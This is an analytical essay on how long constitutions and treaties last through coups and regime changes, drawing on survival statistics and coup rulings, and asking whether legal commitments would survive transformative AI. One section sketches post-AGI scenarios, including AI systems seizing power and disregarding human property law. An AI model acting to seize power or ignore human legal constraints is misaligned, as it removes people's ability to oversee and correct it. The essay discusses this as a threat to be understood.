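# Do constitutions, legal rights and treaties survive radical political change, and would they survive the arrival of transformative AI?

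## What does it mean for a legal commitment to outlast a change of power?

A legal commitment is a rule that people in power adopt now and that whoever holds power later ought to obey. Constitutions, statutes and treaties are the usual forms. Some have lasted centuries longer than the governments that made them, while others ended with the next coup. Political scientists and lawyers have counted enough cases to give some idea of the odds of survival. The practical question is whether a few years of work on a constitutional right, a statute or a treaty would still have any effect after the arrival of transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

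Some people are already betting that legal language drafted now will be used later. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which gives commentary and precedents for each article. The essay *Carving up the future* recommends writing "seed documents" now, on the grounds that negotiators in a hurry will borrow whatever language is available, much as the drafters of the US Constitution borrowed from John Locke. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay addressed to animal advocates, seems to take the opposite view. According to the essay, there is no obvious way for the political dynamics of 2026 to keep any force after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), and nobody has yet even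 described a post-AGI world in which current law still applies.

Both essays could be right, because a new settlement can reuse the wording of a law that has lost all authority. Whether a commitment survives therefore depends on what kind of commitment it is and what we mean by surviving.

### Who makes a commitment, and who can undo it

A constitution is the written document or documents that a state treats as its highest law. (AI companies also use the word for documents that describe how their models should behave.) To cover every independent state since 1789, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts a document as a constitution if it meets any one of three conditions: it has a name such as "Constitution" or "Basic Law"; it contains provisions that make it highest law; or it changes the basic pattern of authority by establishing or suspending an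 executive or a legislature. About nine in ten qualify by name alone, including Israel's Basic Laws, although parliament passes them by ordinary majority. Saudi Arabia's three royal decrees of 1992 qualify only because they set up the system of government.

Who takes part in making a constitution varies a good deal. Brazil's convention of 1987–88 accepted proposals from ordinary citizens. In the 2000s, Burma's military government handpicked its drafters and left out the party that had won 80% of the seats at the last election.

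One legislature can pass an ordinary statute by majority vote, and the next can repeal it the same way. A rule is entrenched if it is harder to change than an ordinary statute. Entrenched rights are usually written into the constitution, so changing them requires a constitutional amendment, which in the United States three quarters of the states must ratify. Some constitutions also contain unamendable clauses, which no lawful procedure can alter.

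All these hurdles make it harder to amend a constitution, which means changing it by its own procedure. They do much less to prevent replacement, which means adopting a new constitution without following that procedure. Elkins and colleagues point out that the framers of the US Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation in this way, ignoring the procedure that the Articles laid down. Because the distinction depends only on procedure, a replacement can change less than an amendment does. South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution several times by formal amendment, while Afghanistan in 1990 made minor changes and announced a new constitution. A ruler can also simply suspend the constitution. Entrenching a right therefore protects it better against future majorities that follow the rules than against people who ignore them.

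The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for other treaties, defines a treaty roughly as a written agreement between states under international law. The United Nations counts 119 parties to the convention. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can negotiate and conclude a treaty without showing any special authority, and the state then consents by signature, ratification or another agreed means.

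Undoing a treaty lawfully is harder than undoing a statute, because other states have a say. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties must agree to any amendment, and a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. A state can withdraw on its own if the treaty has a withdrawal clause, usually after giving notice. Without such a clause, it may do so only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

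A state may also plead a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Transformative AI looks like an obvious basis for this plea against twentieth-century treaties. The plea would be weaker against a treaty that negotiators wrote with transformative AI in mind, though a government could still argue that nobody had foreseen what the AI would do.

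### Text, force and effect

A legal commitment can survive as text, as law, or as an influence on what powerful people do, and it can survive in any one of these ways without surviving in another.

A legal commitment survives as text if its wording remains formally in place. Hitler's government never repealed the Weimar constitution of 1919, but it stripped the document of almost all its authority. A decree of February 1933 suspended its main civil liberties, and the Enabling Act of the following month let the cabinet pass laws that departed from it.

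A legal commitment keeps its legal force after a change of power when courts and officials still treat its words as law. General Pinochet commissioned Chile's 1980 constitution to give his dictatorship an institutional form. It stayed in force through the return to democracy, with significant amendments, so elected governments also governed under it.

A legal commitment survives in effect when it still changes what powerful people do. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down a planned referendum that would have let Álvaro Uribe, a very popular president, run for a third term, and he left office that year.

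A treaty can also remain law after one side stops respecting it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a treaty between two states gives the injured state a ground for ending or suspending the treaty, which remains law until that state acts.

Most statistics on constitutions measure legal force, because it leaves dated records. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as dead when a new, interim or reinstated one replaces it or when someone formally suspends it. They admit that this errs on the side of formalism, and they describe a constitution that a ruler has quietly stopped obeying as persisting "on life support". Such figures probably overstate how long constitutions constrain anyone. They may also understate how long the content lasts, since a new document can repeat much of the old one.

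A commitment's effect is also different from the consequences it leaves behind. *Carving up the future* takes as its model the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, in which Spain and Portugal drew a line dividing the non-Christian world between them within 15 months of Columbus's return, and it notes that Brazilians speak Portuguese today because of that line. The hurried deal had enormous consequences, but it is a poor example of a commitment that lasted, because Spain and Portugal themselves set the line aside in 1750 and no government today does anything differently because the treaty requires it. Such a deal may satisfy someone who only wants to push history in a certain direction, but a right that people can still invoke after the transition (the period in which transformative AI arrives and power is redistributed) needs force and effect as well.

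### From an election to the end of a state

Some changes of power alter much more than others. In a change of government, new people take office under the old rules, as after an election or the death of a king. A regime change alters who may hold power and by what rules, and it can come through revolution, coup or negotiation. Elkins and colleagues date regime changes by shifts of three or more points on the Polity scale, a standard rating that runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. A coup may change the regime or only replace one general with another. A revolution is a regime change that a mass movement forces, and revolutionaries commonly want to remake property, religion or class as well as the government.

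Regimes and constitutions can change independently of each other. Colombia went through several regime changes under a single constitution. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions by 2006, more than any other country, but its government stayed authoritarian for most of that history.

The most radical change is the end of the state itself, as when Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union broke up or North and South Yemen merged. When one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory, lawyers call it state succession. They distinguish it strictly from a change of government, because a treaty binds the state, not the cabinet that signed it. In principle, then, a revolution leaves treaties in force, and only the disappearance of the state puts them in real doubt. Constitutions are at risk from much smaller changes, because a regime change is a dispute over the rules they contain.

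### Hazard rates and survival curves

Researchers who study how long legal commitments last use two quantities from medical statistics. The hazard rate is the chance that a commitment still in force will end in the coming year. The survival curve shows the share of commitments still in force after a given number of years.

Take an invented case: 100 countries adopt constitutions on the same day, and each constitution has a 5% chance of ending in any given year. After one year about 95 are left. After t years the surviving share is 0.95 multiplied by itself t times, which comes to 60% after ten years and 36% after twenty. Half are gone by the fourteenth year, although the average lifespan is twenty, because a few very old survivors pull the average up. (The same thing happens with real constitutions, so a median and a mean for the same data can differ by years.)

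Now suppose that a revolution sweeps all the surviving countries in year eleven and raises the hazard to 50% for that year alone.

| Years since adoption | Survivors, steady 5% hazard | Survivors, with 50% hazard in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 11 | 57 | 30 |
| 20 | 36 | 19 |
| 50 | 8 | 4 |

One bad year reduces a constitution's chance of surviving as much as about thirteen and a half ordinary years do. Real hazards also vary with the constitution's age and the country's condition, and researchers have to allow for constitutions still in force when the study ends, since their full lifespans are not yet known.

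The same arithmetic applies to the question about AI. Suppose the transition comes in year eleven and has a probability q of destroying the commitment. The chance that the commitment survives is then 0.6 × (1 − q). We can estimate figures like the 0.6 reasonably well from historical records, but we can estimate q only by analogy with past upheavals and by argument about what AI changes. The sooner the transition comes, the less the ordinary hazard matters. With five years to wait, the first factor rises to 0.77, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about q. Each commitment has three values of q, one each for its text, its force and its effect, and the value for text is presumably the lowest.

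### Who might hold power after the transition

The size of q depends heavily on who ends up with the most power. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sorts its scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control it. The number of actors seems to matter more for legal commitments, because an actor has more reason to keep a promise to a rival that can still retaliate than to one that cannot.

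The same states may remain in charge after AGI arrives. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on what follows the first successful AGI project, includes a future in which competitors soon catch up and current governments cope without much disruption. In a RAND scenario called "Cold War 2", as summarised by Geopolitic.ro (2025), many actors develop AGI and America's rivals, especially China, gain from it. In these futures, today's constitutions and treaties would still have the same parties and officials, so history would be a fairly direct guide to whether they would survive.

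One state, or a coalition, may come to dominate. In RAND's "The New '90s" scenario, the United States is ahead of everyone else. Forethought considers a more extreme scenario, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that the first project to build AGI could disarm every other military and become a de facto world government. Treaties would then face the commitment problem, in which the stronger side will later have reason to break a promise that all sides want now. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes this as an enforcement problem, because great powers have no authority above them to enforce their agreements the way courts enforce private contracts.

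A small group may rule, inside a state or through a company. Forethought thinks autocracy is likely if a private developer trains its AGI to obey the chief executive. If the AGI answers to the company's normal governance, power would rest with the largest shareholders. Forethought also rates a company as the least likely kind of project to become a world government, since the state where it operates starts with far more hard power and can take it over. That seems right as long as the state notices in time. If a company did prevail, treaty law would fit it badly, because the United Nations convention covers only agreements between states. The company would be a party to none of them, while the state that had signed might remain bound but unable to comply.

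Finally, AI systems may hold power themselves, either because they seize it or because people hand it over gradually. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses a thought experiment to examine whether human property rights would survive this. It describes a city whose laws give most of the property to ordinary mice and require the human residents to obey whatever the mice decide by running across a board of options. The mice cannot make anyone comply, and the thought experiment is meant to show that humans would have no more leverage over much more capable AI. Laws protecting human property could then stay on the books for years with no effect.

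But infants also own property that they cannot defend. They keep it because adults backed by courts and police have their own reasons to protect it, so a weak owner's rights can last as long as someone strong wants them to.

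## How long do constitutions last, and what ends them?

The 5% yearly hazard in the invented example above is fairly close to the historical one. Elkins and colleagues counted 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006, excluding the United Kingdom. By 2006 governments had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The researchers estimate that half of all constitutions end by age 18, which implies a hazard of roughly 3.8% a year.

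The survival curve counts a constitution still in force in 2006 as surviving to the age it had reached by then, and leaves it out of the figures for later ages. The analysis uses calendar years, so if a country adopted two constitutions in one year, it counts only the later one. It therefore misses a handful that lasted weeks or months.

### Nine years or nineteen?

Published figures for the typical lifespan differ. *Well constituted constitutions*, an April 2007 article from the University of Illinois College of Liberal Arts and Sciences, gives an average of 16 years for about 760 constitutions. The July 2007 paper gives a mean of 17, and the 2009 book that followed gives 19. Gaps of a year or two are unsurprising while researchers are still adding cases.

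A bigger problem is that two summaries of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) disagree about how long constitutions last. According to Cambridge University Press's summary, only half of constitutions last more than nine years. An otherwise identical summary on the website of the University of Illinois's Cline Center gives nineteen years.

The correct figure is almost certainly nineteen years, not nine. The book's own *Conclusion* gives a predicted life expectancy of nineteen years and notes that Thomas Jefferson proposed the same figure as an expiry date for constitutions. Jefferson reckoned that most of the adults alive when a constitution was adopted would be dead after nineteen years. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton 2014) also cites nineteen from the book. *The Continued Renaissance of Comparative Constitutional Law* (Hirschl 2010) repeats the nine, but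 also reports from the book that the average citizen outside North America should expect to see four constitutions in a lifetime, which fits nineteen years much better than nine. It is less clear whether nineteen is a median or a mean, since the Cline Center's summary treats it as a median and Ginsburg and Melton treat it as a mean.

### Do constitutions get safer with age?

A constitution's risk of ending seems to fall with age. If the risk stayed at 3.8% a year, about 15% of constitutions would reach the age of fifty, but Elkins and colleagues estimate that 19% do (or 25%, elsewhere in the same paper). Between the ages of 18 and 50, the risk averages about 3% a year if 19% reach fifty and about 2% if 25% do.

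Their main statistical model, the Weibull model, allows for such a decline. It gives the share of constitutions surviving to age t as exp(−(t/a)^p), where a sets the time scale and p sets the trend in the hazard. The hazard is constant if p is 1 and falls with age if p is below 1. If half of constitutions survive to age 18 and 19% survive to age 50, p is about 0.86. A constitution twice as old as another would then have a hazard only about 10% lower.

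A Weibull curve cannot capture the actual pattern, in which the hazard peaks around the ages of ten and thirty-five and constitutions do not begin to stabilize until they are nearly fifty. About 7% end before their second birthday. The paper calls this high infant mortality, although a constant hazard of 3.8% a year would produce about the same number. Constitutions in Latin America and Africa do end early more often than that rate predicts, with 15% gone within their first year.

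The oldest constitutions are better evidence that the yearly risk of a constitution ending is not constant. Ginsburg and Melton count 37 constitutions that 18 states adopted between 1789 and 1814. Two of them, the American and the Norwegian, were still in force in 2014. If each constitution had a 3.8% chance of ending every year, the chance that at least one of the 37 would last two centuries would be about one in sixty.

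But the hazard could fall for the whole group even if no single constitution gets safer as it ages, because the fragile ones may end first and leave the sturdy ones behind. Countries differ enough for this to matter. Haiti and the Dominican Republic alone account for 7% of all constitutions since 1789. *Book Review* (2009), a blog post on the book, argues that two such outliers can shift a global average and that the book should use more medians. The 2007 mean is also puzzling, because with a fifth of constitutions alive at fifty, it should be well above the median of 18. Presumably it averages the ages reached so far, which would count a constitution from 2005 as having lasted one year.

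The average lifespan of a constitution varies between regions by a factor of three or more. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, recalculated some of these averages from newer data, using slightly different regions.

| Region | Mean years, Elkins and colleagues (to 2006) | Mean years, Jones (to 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10.2 | – |
| Latin America | 12.4 | 15.2, with the Caribbean |
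| Asia | 19 | – |
| Western Europe | 32 | 43, with the US and Canada |
| Oceania | – | 52 |

### What raises and lowers the risk

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to a ruler who wants to do something the constitution forbids. A war or an economic crisis may make the constitution's limits harder to respect, or may bring in a new ruler who is less attached to them. The ruler first decides whether to accept the limits. A ruler who doesn't can either change the constitution from within, by amendment or a friendly court ruling, or go around it by suspending or replacing it. Both decisions depend on how easy the legal route is and on whether other politicians, officials and citizens will resist.

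Presidential term limits illustrate all three outcomes. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from standing again in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina got their term limits amended, and the constitutions survived. Mexico's 1917 constitution has kept presidents to a single term ever since. But it did not match the country's actual politics until the 1940s, and it brought real electoral competition only after amendments in the 1990s. The census lists it as continuously in force, even though the term limit had its full effect for decades while other clauses had little.

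The researchers tested the theory by running their model on 12,454 country-years from 185 countries, which included 571 replacements. They report the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means a factor doubles the yearly hazard of replacement when the other measured factors stay the same, and a ratio of 0.5 means the factor halves that hazard.

| Factor | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Coup (that year and the next two) | 2.21 |
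| Adoption since 1945, compared with before 1919 | 1.72 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 |
| Each new constitution next door in the past five years | 1.12 |
| Each point of movement towards autocracy on the Polity scale | 1.09 |
| Change of leader by constitutional means | 0.83 |
| A court with power to review laws against the constitution | 0.57 |
| Longest text, compared with the shortest | 0.26 |
| Easiest amendment procedure, compared with the hardest | 0.05 |

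A coup raises an annual hazard of 3.8% to about 8.4%. Over the three years in which the model counts the coup's effect, the chance of losing the constitution rises from 11% to 23%. This is lower than one might expect, but the model counts separately the riots, purges and slide towards autocracy that often accompany coups. Without the structural factors, a coup multiplies the hazard by 3.37 instead of about 2.2. Gains and losses of territory and moves towards democracy had no statistically significant effect.

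Public ratification, by referendum or elected convention, is associated with longer-lived constitutions only where politics is reasonably open. Its hazard ratio is 1.41, multiplied by 0.91 for each point on the paper's 0-to-20 democracy scale. In the most closed dictatorships, ratification is therefore associated with a 41% higher risk of the constitution ending at any given time. The difference disappears at a score of about four, and above that ratified constitutions tend to last longer. The paper's explanation is that a dictator's referendum does not confer real legitimacy.

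The result for length surprised the researchers, who had expected detailed constitutions to fail sooner because they would be harder to adapt. Ginsburg and Melton suggested that detail is a sign that the parties trusted each other enough to agree, and that it settles disputes in a crisis and gives interest groups something to defend. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Epstein and Martin, who specialise in empirical legal research, have criticised how the book measures specificity.

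All these ratios are correlations, and in some the causation probably runs the other way. A ruler who already accepts limits is more likely to permit a strong court, so the court's apparent effect may be due to the ruler's restraint. In the book's chapter on mortality, Elkins and colleagues liken the effect of good design to that of motorcycle helmets, which cut deaths by 39%. But a helmet protects even a reckless rider, whereas a reckless ruler can abolish the court. Hirschl similarly complains that the book measures design more carefully than the social and political setting. The 2007 paper also fills gaps in its data with the average for the year, which it warns can make marginal results look firmer than they are.

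### Does an easy amendment procedure keep a constitution alive?

The study's largest effect, that of ease of amendment, is also its most disputed. A constitution that is one standard deviation easier to amend than the mean has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder. The yearly risk of ending is about 0.7% for the first and 4% for the second.

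Elkins and colleagues built their own measure of amendment difficulty because none existed for so many countries. They estimated how well each procedural rule, such as the majority required or the number of bodies that must agree, predicted whether a country amended its constitution in a given year. They then set all factors other than the rules to their averages and calculated how often each constitution would be amended under its rules.

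Two of the three researchers, Ginsburg and Melton, later undermined this approach. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), they studied 790 constitutions and found that the procedural rules for amendment had no statistically significant effect on how often countries amended them. A country's "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, predicted amendments better. They had no surveys of these attitudes, so they used how often the country had amended its previous constitution as a measure.

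Their result is about how often constitutions are amended, not how long they last. But it bears on the 2007 explanation, which is that an easy amendment procedure saves a constitution by letting a frustrated ruler change it instead of replacing it. If the procedure doesn't affect how often constitutions are amended, the 70% and 13% may partly reflect the habits of the countries that happen to have easy procedures.

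Contiades and Fotiadou criticize the 2015 paper in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016). They argue that a count of past amendments does not measure culture, and that grouping democracies with dictatorships makes little sense if culture matters. Tsebelis, in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021), argues that when a model of a country's present amendment rate includes its past rate, the past rate accounts for much of the variation and can make the rules look irrelevant when they are not.

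Tsebelis then tried a different test on 94 democracies, using an index of how many actors must agree to an amendment and by what majorities. He weighted amendments by their importance, so a technical correction counted less than a new system of government. Countries with more rigid rules had fewer important amendments. Flexible rules allowed important amendments but did not guarantee them, since people also have to want them.

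Studies disagree about whether rigid rules reduce amendments. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six works suggesting that they do and four that found no effect. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, compared amendment rates in 54 countries with survey-based indices of national culture instead of past amendments, and favoured the cultural explanation. Rules probably matter in democracies, where politicians generally follow them, and matter little elsewhere. The gap between 70% and 13% is probably exaggerated.

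Norway shows how flexibility might help a constitution last. An amendment must be proposed in one parliament and approved by a two-thirds vote in a later one, after an election. Norwegian scholars have identified 316 amendments in 67 years since 1814, and the country used them to move from a monarchy with a propertied electorate to parliamentary government with universal suffrage. The US constitution is even older and far harder to amend, but American judges have reinterpreted it heavily, which the 2007 paper treats as a substitute for amendment.

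Easy amendment may help a constitution last because people can remove the parts they no longer want, so a lasting constitution doesn't guarantee that any particular right in it will last. Norway's constitution originally barred Jews from the kingdom, and parliament dropped the ban in 1851. Parliament could have used the same procedure to remove a clause that deserved to stay.

### The record since 2006

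Ginsburg and Melton counted more than 900 constitutions written from 1789 to 2014, of which only 14 had reached the age of 100. Eight years of new constitutions cannot explain the whole increase from 792, so the researchers must also have found or reclassified older ones. Version 6 of their dataset, which the Comparative Constitutions Project announced in *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* in April 2026, runs through 2025 and covers more than 20,600 country-years. It adds four new constitutions (Tunisia 2022, Gabon 2024, Togo 2024 and Guinea 2025), Syria's suspension and interim charter of 2025, and 74 amendments.

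Countries may be replacing their constitutions less often than they used to. In the 2007 model, constitutions adopted since 1945 had a 72% higher risk of ending in any given year, but Jones finds that in Western Europe and much of Latin America post-war constitutions have lasted longer than earlier ones. France's thirteen pre-war constitutions lasted an average of 12 years and its two post-war ones 39.5. Venezuela's average rose from 6.5 years to 15, although Argentina's fell from 37.5 to under 15. Both findings could be true, since Jones leaves out Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, where many new states have appeared since 1945.

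(Jones's headline comparison for Latin America and the Caribbean, a mean of 18 years before the war and 31 after it, needs some care. The mean for all 289 constitutions in the region is 15, which is lower than both, so Jones seems to have averaged the countries' averages. Jamaica's one constitution then counts for as much as the Dominican Republic's ten.)

The year 2025 fits a slowdown. *A Year in Constitution-Building* (Oancea, 2026), a review from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, reports that Guinea was the only country to adopt a new constitution, and it did so under a military regime. The Gambia's parliament rejected a draft, Haiti's transitional government gave up on another, and Ecuador's voters refused to call a constituent assembly. International IDEA's fuller report on the year, *Annual Review of Constitution-Building* (Abebe, Hickey and colleagues), adds that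 Madagascar suspended its constitution when the army took power. Counting Syria, three of roughly 190 constitutions ended, while a 3.8% hazard would predict about seven. With so few cases in a single year, the difference could easily be chance.

Rulers made much more use of amendments. Oancea finds that anti-democratic actors drove the overwhelming majority of those adopted in 2025. Chad and El Salvador removed presidential term limits, and Nicaragua created a co-presidency for the president's wife. Amendment is the legal route in the 2007 theory, and these constitutions all count as survivors. In Fiji, by contrast, Abebe and colleagues describe amendment thresholds so high that reform was nearly impossible until judges reinterpreted them in 2025.

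For a commitment that has to last until the transition, the hazard in the country that makes it matters more than the global average. At the average hazard of 3.8% a year, a constitution has a 68% chance of lasting another ten years. None of the 25 countries in Jones's group for Western Europe and North America has adopted a new constitution this century. That is about 600 country-years without a replacement, which suggests a current hazard below roughly 0.5% a year and a ten-year chance of survival above 95%. However, none of those countries has had a successful coup or lost a war on its own soil in that time, so we can learn very little about q from their record.

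## Which constitutions survive revolutions, coups and transitions?

Constitutions have had a roughly even chance of keeping their legal force through an upheaval, and a somewhat better chance when the upheaval led to autocracy. Elkins and colleagues report that countries adopted a new constitution within three years of about half of transitions towards democracy and about a third of transitions towards autocracy. They also find that more than half of constitutions outlive major shocks such as wars, internal violence and coups.

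Both rates are above the ordinary one, which is about 11% over three years at a hazard of 3.8% a year. But "within three years" may include the years before the transition as well as those after it, which would make the window seven years and the ordinary rate 24%. Countries prone to regime change probably also replace constitutions more often in stable periods, so the transition itself may add less than the raw rates suggest. Moves towards democracy had no clear effect of their own in the 2007 model, so the unrest around a transition may account for most of the extra replacements.

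About half of all replacements had no regime change within three years of them.

### Why the counts differ

In a later count, 93 of 141 transitions to democracy between 1900 and 2010 (66%) came with a new constitution, compared with about 50% in the 2007 data. The 2007 data count any shift of three points on the Polity scale as a transition, so they include dictatorships that merely became milder and had less reason to write a new constitution. They also go back to 1789 and leave out constitutions adopted more than three years after the transition. (Pinochet's came seven years after his coup.) These differences could plausibly explain the whole gap.

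Definitions can matter far more than this. Couto, Lopes and Albala (2025), in *A Constitution I Am Used To?*, write that 14 of 18 Latin American countries have replaced their constitutions since the region's military regimes fell. Yet their own table of 17 countries shows only four replacements after the return to democracy: Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Venezuela. The table lists no change for Brazil, which became democratic in 1985 and adopted a constitution in 1988. It seems to leave out constitutions that completed a transition and to count only those that came later. It also leaves out Peru's constitution of 1993, because an autocratic government made it. Depending on the definition, then, either 78% or 24% of the region's constitutions gave way. (Colombia is among the four in the table, but the text names it as a country that never changed its constitution.)

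Couto and colleagues looked for combinations of conditions that keep a constitution in place, rather than average effects. They found four combinations associated with survival, and a long list of rights was especially prominent in them. The evidence is suggestive at best because it covers 17 countries and only four replacements, particularly since coding Brazil differently would change the outcome they are explaining.

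The broader definition seems better for estimating q, because someone who relied on the old constitution loses it whether the new one arrives during the transition or twenty years into a democracy.

### Keeping the document and changing the regime

Colombia's 1886 constitution outlasted a military government in the 1950s and the power-sharing pact between Liberals and Conservatives that followed. Colombians replaced the constitution only in 1991, 33 years after civilian rule returned. The parties had amended it heavily by then, so new rulers could get much of what they wanted without writing a new one.

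The Dominican Republic is the opposite case. It adopted a new constitution every five and a half years on average between 1844 and 2006, while its style of government hardly changed. Knowing that a new constitution was coming would have helped very little in predicting who would hold power or how they would use it.

Germany's Weimar constitution stayed in place after 1933, but almost everything it regulated changed. Hitler's government took the first steps through the constitution's own procedures. In February 1933, President Hindenburg issued a decree under Article 48, which let the president suspend certain rights in an emergency. The Enabling Act, which let the cabinet pass laws, needed a two-thirds majority because it altered the constitution. The government obtained that majority after arresting Communist deputies or driving them into hiding. Laws passed under the act were not allowed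 to affect the existence of the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states, and the act was to expire after four years. The government abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934 and renewed the act in 1937, 1939 and 1943.

The dictatorship ignored the constitution but still renewed an enabling law under it, probably because the appearance of legality was useful and easy to maintain. Judges and civil servants could go on telling themselves that they were applying the law, and a new constitution would have meant writing down what the ruler could not do.

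The Weimar case suggests that the replacement rate may be lower after moves towards autocracy because an autocrat who can ignore a constitution has less need to replace it. Elkins and colleagues would still count such a constitution as surviving. The one-third rate is therefore a fair estimate of how often constitutions lose their formal status, but it seriously underestimates how often they stop protecting anyone.

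### What courts do after a coup

After a coup, a detainee usually asks a court whether the new rulers' orders are law. The judges owe their positions to the constitution that the coup overthrew, so they have to decide whether it still exists.

Many courts have turned to the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's theory of what makes a law valid. For Kelsen, a fine is valid because a statute authorises it, the statute is valid because the constitution authorises parliament to pass it, and the constitution may be valid because an earlier constitution provided for it. The chain ends at the first constitution, which no law authorises. Lawyers presuppose that people ought to obey it, an assumption Kelsen called the basic norm. This assumption makes sense only while people generally do obey. If revolutionaries overthrow the constitution and the population obeys them instead, lawyers presuppose a new basic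 norm, and the revolutionaries' orders become the source of law.

Pakistan's Supreme Court turned this theory into a rule for deciding cases. On 7 October 1958 President Iskandar Mirza abrogated the constitution of 1956 and declared martial law. Twenty days later, in *State v. Dosso*, the Supreme Court held that the coup had succeeded and was therefore a "basic law-creating fact". The case concerned a colonial regulation of 1901 on crimes in the tribal areas, which two High Courts had struck down in 1957 for violating constitutional rights. The Supreme Court held that those rights had disappeared with the constitution, so the High Courts' orders lapsed. According to Frontline, an Indian magazine, General Ayub Khan removed Mirza and sent him into exile the day after the judgment.

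*Jurisprudence of Successful Treason* (Mahmud 1994) surveys all known rulings on coups in former colonies with common-law courts. It covers 13 main cases from 11 jurisdictions, and in every case but one the courts validated a usurper who was still in power. The table gives six of these cases and two later ones from Pakistan.

| Case | Was the usurper still in power? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dosso, Pakistan, 1958 | Yes | Valid, because the coup succeeded |
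| Matovu, Uganda, 1966 | Yes | Valid, because the new constitution was effective |
| Lakanmi, Nigeria, 1970 | Yes | Court struck down military decrees |
| Jilani, Pakistan, 1972 | No | Illegal, with some acts condoned |
| Liasi, Cyprus, 1975 | No | Illegal |
| Bhutto, Pakistan, 1977 | Yes | Valid, as a necessity |
| Zafar Ali Shah, Pakistan, 2000 | Yes | Valid, as a necessity |
| Sindh High Court Bar Association, Pakistan, 2009 | No | Unconstitutional |

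The Jilani judgment overruled Dosso and remains the best-known attack on this use of Kelsen. The judges pointed out that Kelsen was describing how legal systems work, not giving courts a rule for deciding cases. They added that seizing power is not enough, because a new order becomes valid only when citizens habitually obey it, and nobody could have known after twenty days whether they would. Dosso's reasoning is also circular, as the judges came close to saying. A court that declares a coup effective helps to make it effective, because officials and citizens take their cue from the court.

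These are good arguments, but by the time the court accepted them, the general whose coup it was judging had already given up power. When the army took over again in 1977, the new regime denied that it had abrogated the 1973 constitution, because Article 6 made subverting it treason, and said that certain parts were merely "in abeyance". The Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge, and within two days the regime removed the chief justice, Yaqub Ali, who had written one of the fiercest passages in Jilani. The remaining judges rejected Kelsen again. They ruled that the constitution was still the supreme law, that the military ruler could amend it, and that necessity justified a temporary departure from it, which lasted more than eight years.

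In *Syed Zafar Ali Shah and others versus General Pervez Musharraf* (2000), the Supreme Court of Pakistan accepted another military takeover, again under the doctrine of necessity, according to the newspaper Dawn. Courting the Law's *How the Lawyers’ Movement Reshaped the SHCBA Verdict* recounts that the court also validated Musharraf's emergency of November 2007 on that ground, then overturned the ruling in 2009. Musharraf had left office by then.

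In April 1970 Nigeria's judges defied a military government that was still in control. They held that the 1963 constitution still bound the government, and they struck down a decree that shielded its tribunals from judicial review. Fifteen days later the government decreed that the events of 1966 had been a revolution and that any such ruling was void. The Supreme Court gave way in its next major case on the subject.

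Mahmud advises courts to decline to rule on whether a coup is valid, treating it as a political question. Judges would then avoid both a fight they cannot win and an endorsement that the usurper can use. This would probably protect the courts better than open defiance did in Nigeria, but it would not protect the constitution, because the usurper would keep governing. The Pakistani record suggests that commitments that depend on judges to enforce them, such as a constitution, can regain some legal force after being broken, but usually only after the people who broke them have lost power for other reasons.

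### Why ordinary law carries on

Contracts, marriages and criminal codes usually survive regime change much more easily than constitutions do. This needs explaining because, on Kelsen's theory, every statute rests on the constitution and should lapse with it. New rulers prevent that lapse with a short clause that keeps existing law in force. After Pakistan's 1958 coup, the Laws (Continuance in Force) Order kept all laws in force and required officials to govern as nearly as possible in line with the "late Constitution", subject to whatever the martial law regime decided.

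Such a clause keeps the content of the old laws but gives them a new source of authority. A lease signed before the coup is still enforceable afterwards, in the same court and on the same terms, but the tenant's protection now depends on the new ruler, who can change the law at will. Constitutional rights do not continue automatically. In Dosso, the court held that fundamental rights were no longer law unless the regime expressly enacted them again. The frontier regulation of 1901 thus survived both the end of British rule and the end of the constitution that two courts had used against it.

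Democratic constitutions use similar clauses but apply a different test to earlier laws. Article 123 of West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 kept earlier law in force unless it conflicted with the Basic Law. Laws kept in force this way include the German Civil Code, which took effect in 1900 and has governed contracts under the Kaiser, the Weimar Republic, Hitler and the Federal Republic, though with many changes.

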